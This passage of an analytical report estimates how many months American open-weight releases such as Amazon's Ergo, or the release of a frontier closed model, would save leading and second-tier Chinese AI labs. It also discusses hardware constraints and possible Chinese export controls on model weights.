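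Hardware can make a release more or less useful than its scores suggest. Amazon designed Ergo to run on its own Trainium chips, and TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), thought it unclear how easily others could run it at first. A Chinese lab that downloads the weights doesn't get the speed of Ergo's fastest mode. Millward's *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (2026) reports that this mode produces 2,200 tokens a second on Amazon's newest chips, compared with just over 400 in the standard service.

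A lab with few chips may prefer a smaller model that it can run, even if that model is weaker. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, well under half as many as Kimi K3, so it needs much less memory. OpenAI compressed gpt-oss-120b to about four bits per weight, so it fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. These savings matter little for China's best models, since the leading labs can run large ones.

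### If Beijing limits openness

Second-tier Chinese labs depend on the leading ones to keep publishing, which the Chinese government could stop. In July 2026 officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the rules would cover transferring models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for open release by 22 October, so the government seems to want to supervise open releases rather than ban them.

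Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the Chinese government has not decided how to balance openness against control. President Xi Jinping called for both open source and security in a speech that July. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a ban on open-weight models, since China already monitors its internet closely, but thinks the danger of cyberattacks on Chinese interests might. Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, similarly told the South China Morning Post that China may find models with abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos too dangerous to publish (Shen, 2026, *China weighs open-weight AI’s security risks against national tech innovation strategy*).

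The time American releases save Chinese labs would depend on whether those labs could still use one another's models. If the government barred exports of model weights but let Chinese labs share them with one another under contract, the labs would still have strong substitutes for American models, and an American release would save them no more time than it does now. If the leading labs instead closed their models to everyone, second-tier labs would lose their best substitute.

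If Moonshot had kept K3.1 Pro closed, the best Chinese open model in Amazon's table would have been GLM-5.3, which Ergo beats on eleven of the twelve benchmarks. Ergo would then have saved some second-tier labs time, but not Moonshot, which would still have had its own better model. Labs can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded, so if Chinese labs stopped publishing models, the value of American releases would rise gradually as the published Chinese models aged.

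### Two imagined releases

Suppose an American company publishes another model at Ergo's level in December 2026. A leading Chinese lab already has an equally good model or can download one, so the release would directly save it no time. The range is zero to two weeks, because the new model might have an unusual skill or use a new method. For a second-tier lab, the best guess is also zero, because it can use K3.1 Pro. The range for that lab is zero to one month, because it might have too few chips for K3.1 Pro and find no smaller Chinese model that is as good.

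Now suppose that an American company publishes the weights of the best public closed model, a month after launching it as a hosted service. Let F be the time a leading Chinese lab would still need to match it. With the weights, the lab has a model of that strength after the adoption delay, ℓ. The release can't bring that date forward by more than

F − ℓ,

and it brings it forward by less if another source would have supplied an equal model before F. Distillation from the hosted version is not an extra source to subtract, because Chinese labs were already training on American models' answers during the period from which analysts forecast F.

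Estimates of when Moonshot would match Mythos Preview ranged from 8 to 11 months after the model's launch. The usual backward-looking lag of about five months is a reasonable low estimate. Subtracting the month that has already passed puts F between 4 and 10 months, with a best guess of 7.

The adoption delay, ℓ, is also uncertain. Lambert suggested to Brand that a model of K3's size might take an extra month before people could train it further and use it at scale. Brand expected a shorter delay, because hosting companies now often receive the weights early. A formerly closed model might have an unfamiliar design, so ℓ could be one to three months. The direct saving is then one to nine months, with a best guess of five.

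If the lab's pace doesn't change, its later models would also come at most five months earlier, on the best guess. The gain would probably be smaller than that, since the weights come without the data, code and experience the lab would have gained by building the model itself.

AI-assisted research could push the saving above this five-month limit, but only if the released model is better at research than the lab's own model would have been at the same overall level. If the two are equally good at research, the release gives the lab the same help it would eventually have had from its own model, five months earlier, so the saving is still five months.

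A Chinese model could match an American one on a broad index and still be a weaker research assistant. In Amazon's tests, K3.1 Pro slightly outscored Fable 5.2 on DeepSWE but scored 13.1 against Fable's 72.6 on very long tasks, which resemble research more closely. Suppose the released model makes the lab's work 10 per cent faster than the lab's own equal-scoring model would. A goal twelve months beyond the released model's level would then take 10.9 months, which raises the total saving from five months to about six. If the work is 30 per cent faster, the total saving is nearly eight months. The gain would be smaller at a lab that lacked the chips to run many agents, or that already used the hosted version through intermediaries.

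A second-tier lab might save more time than a leading one. Without the release, the second-tier lab would have to wait for a Chinese lab to publish an equal model and then spend time adopting it. If both models took equally long to adopt, the release would save the lab the whole wait of 4 to 10 months. The lab would need enough chips to run the model.

| Imagined release, December 2026 | Leading Chinese lab | Second-tier Chinese lab |
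|---|---|---|
| A model at Ergo's level | 0–2 weeks; best guess 0 | 0–1 month; best guess 0 |
| The best public closed model, direct saving only | 1–9 months; best guess 5 | 4–10 months; best guess 7 |

These ranges are judgements, and F is the most uncertain number in them. An ECI score for K3.1 Pro would help most in refining them. The estimates for the closed model would move towards the lower ends of their ranges if the score showed that Moonshot had matched or exceeded its earlier pace, and towards the upper ends if K3.1 Pro had gained mainly in coding.
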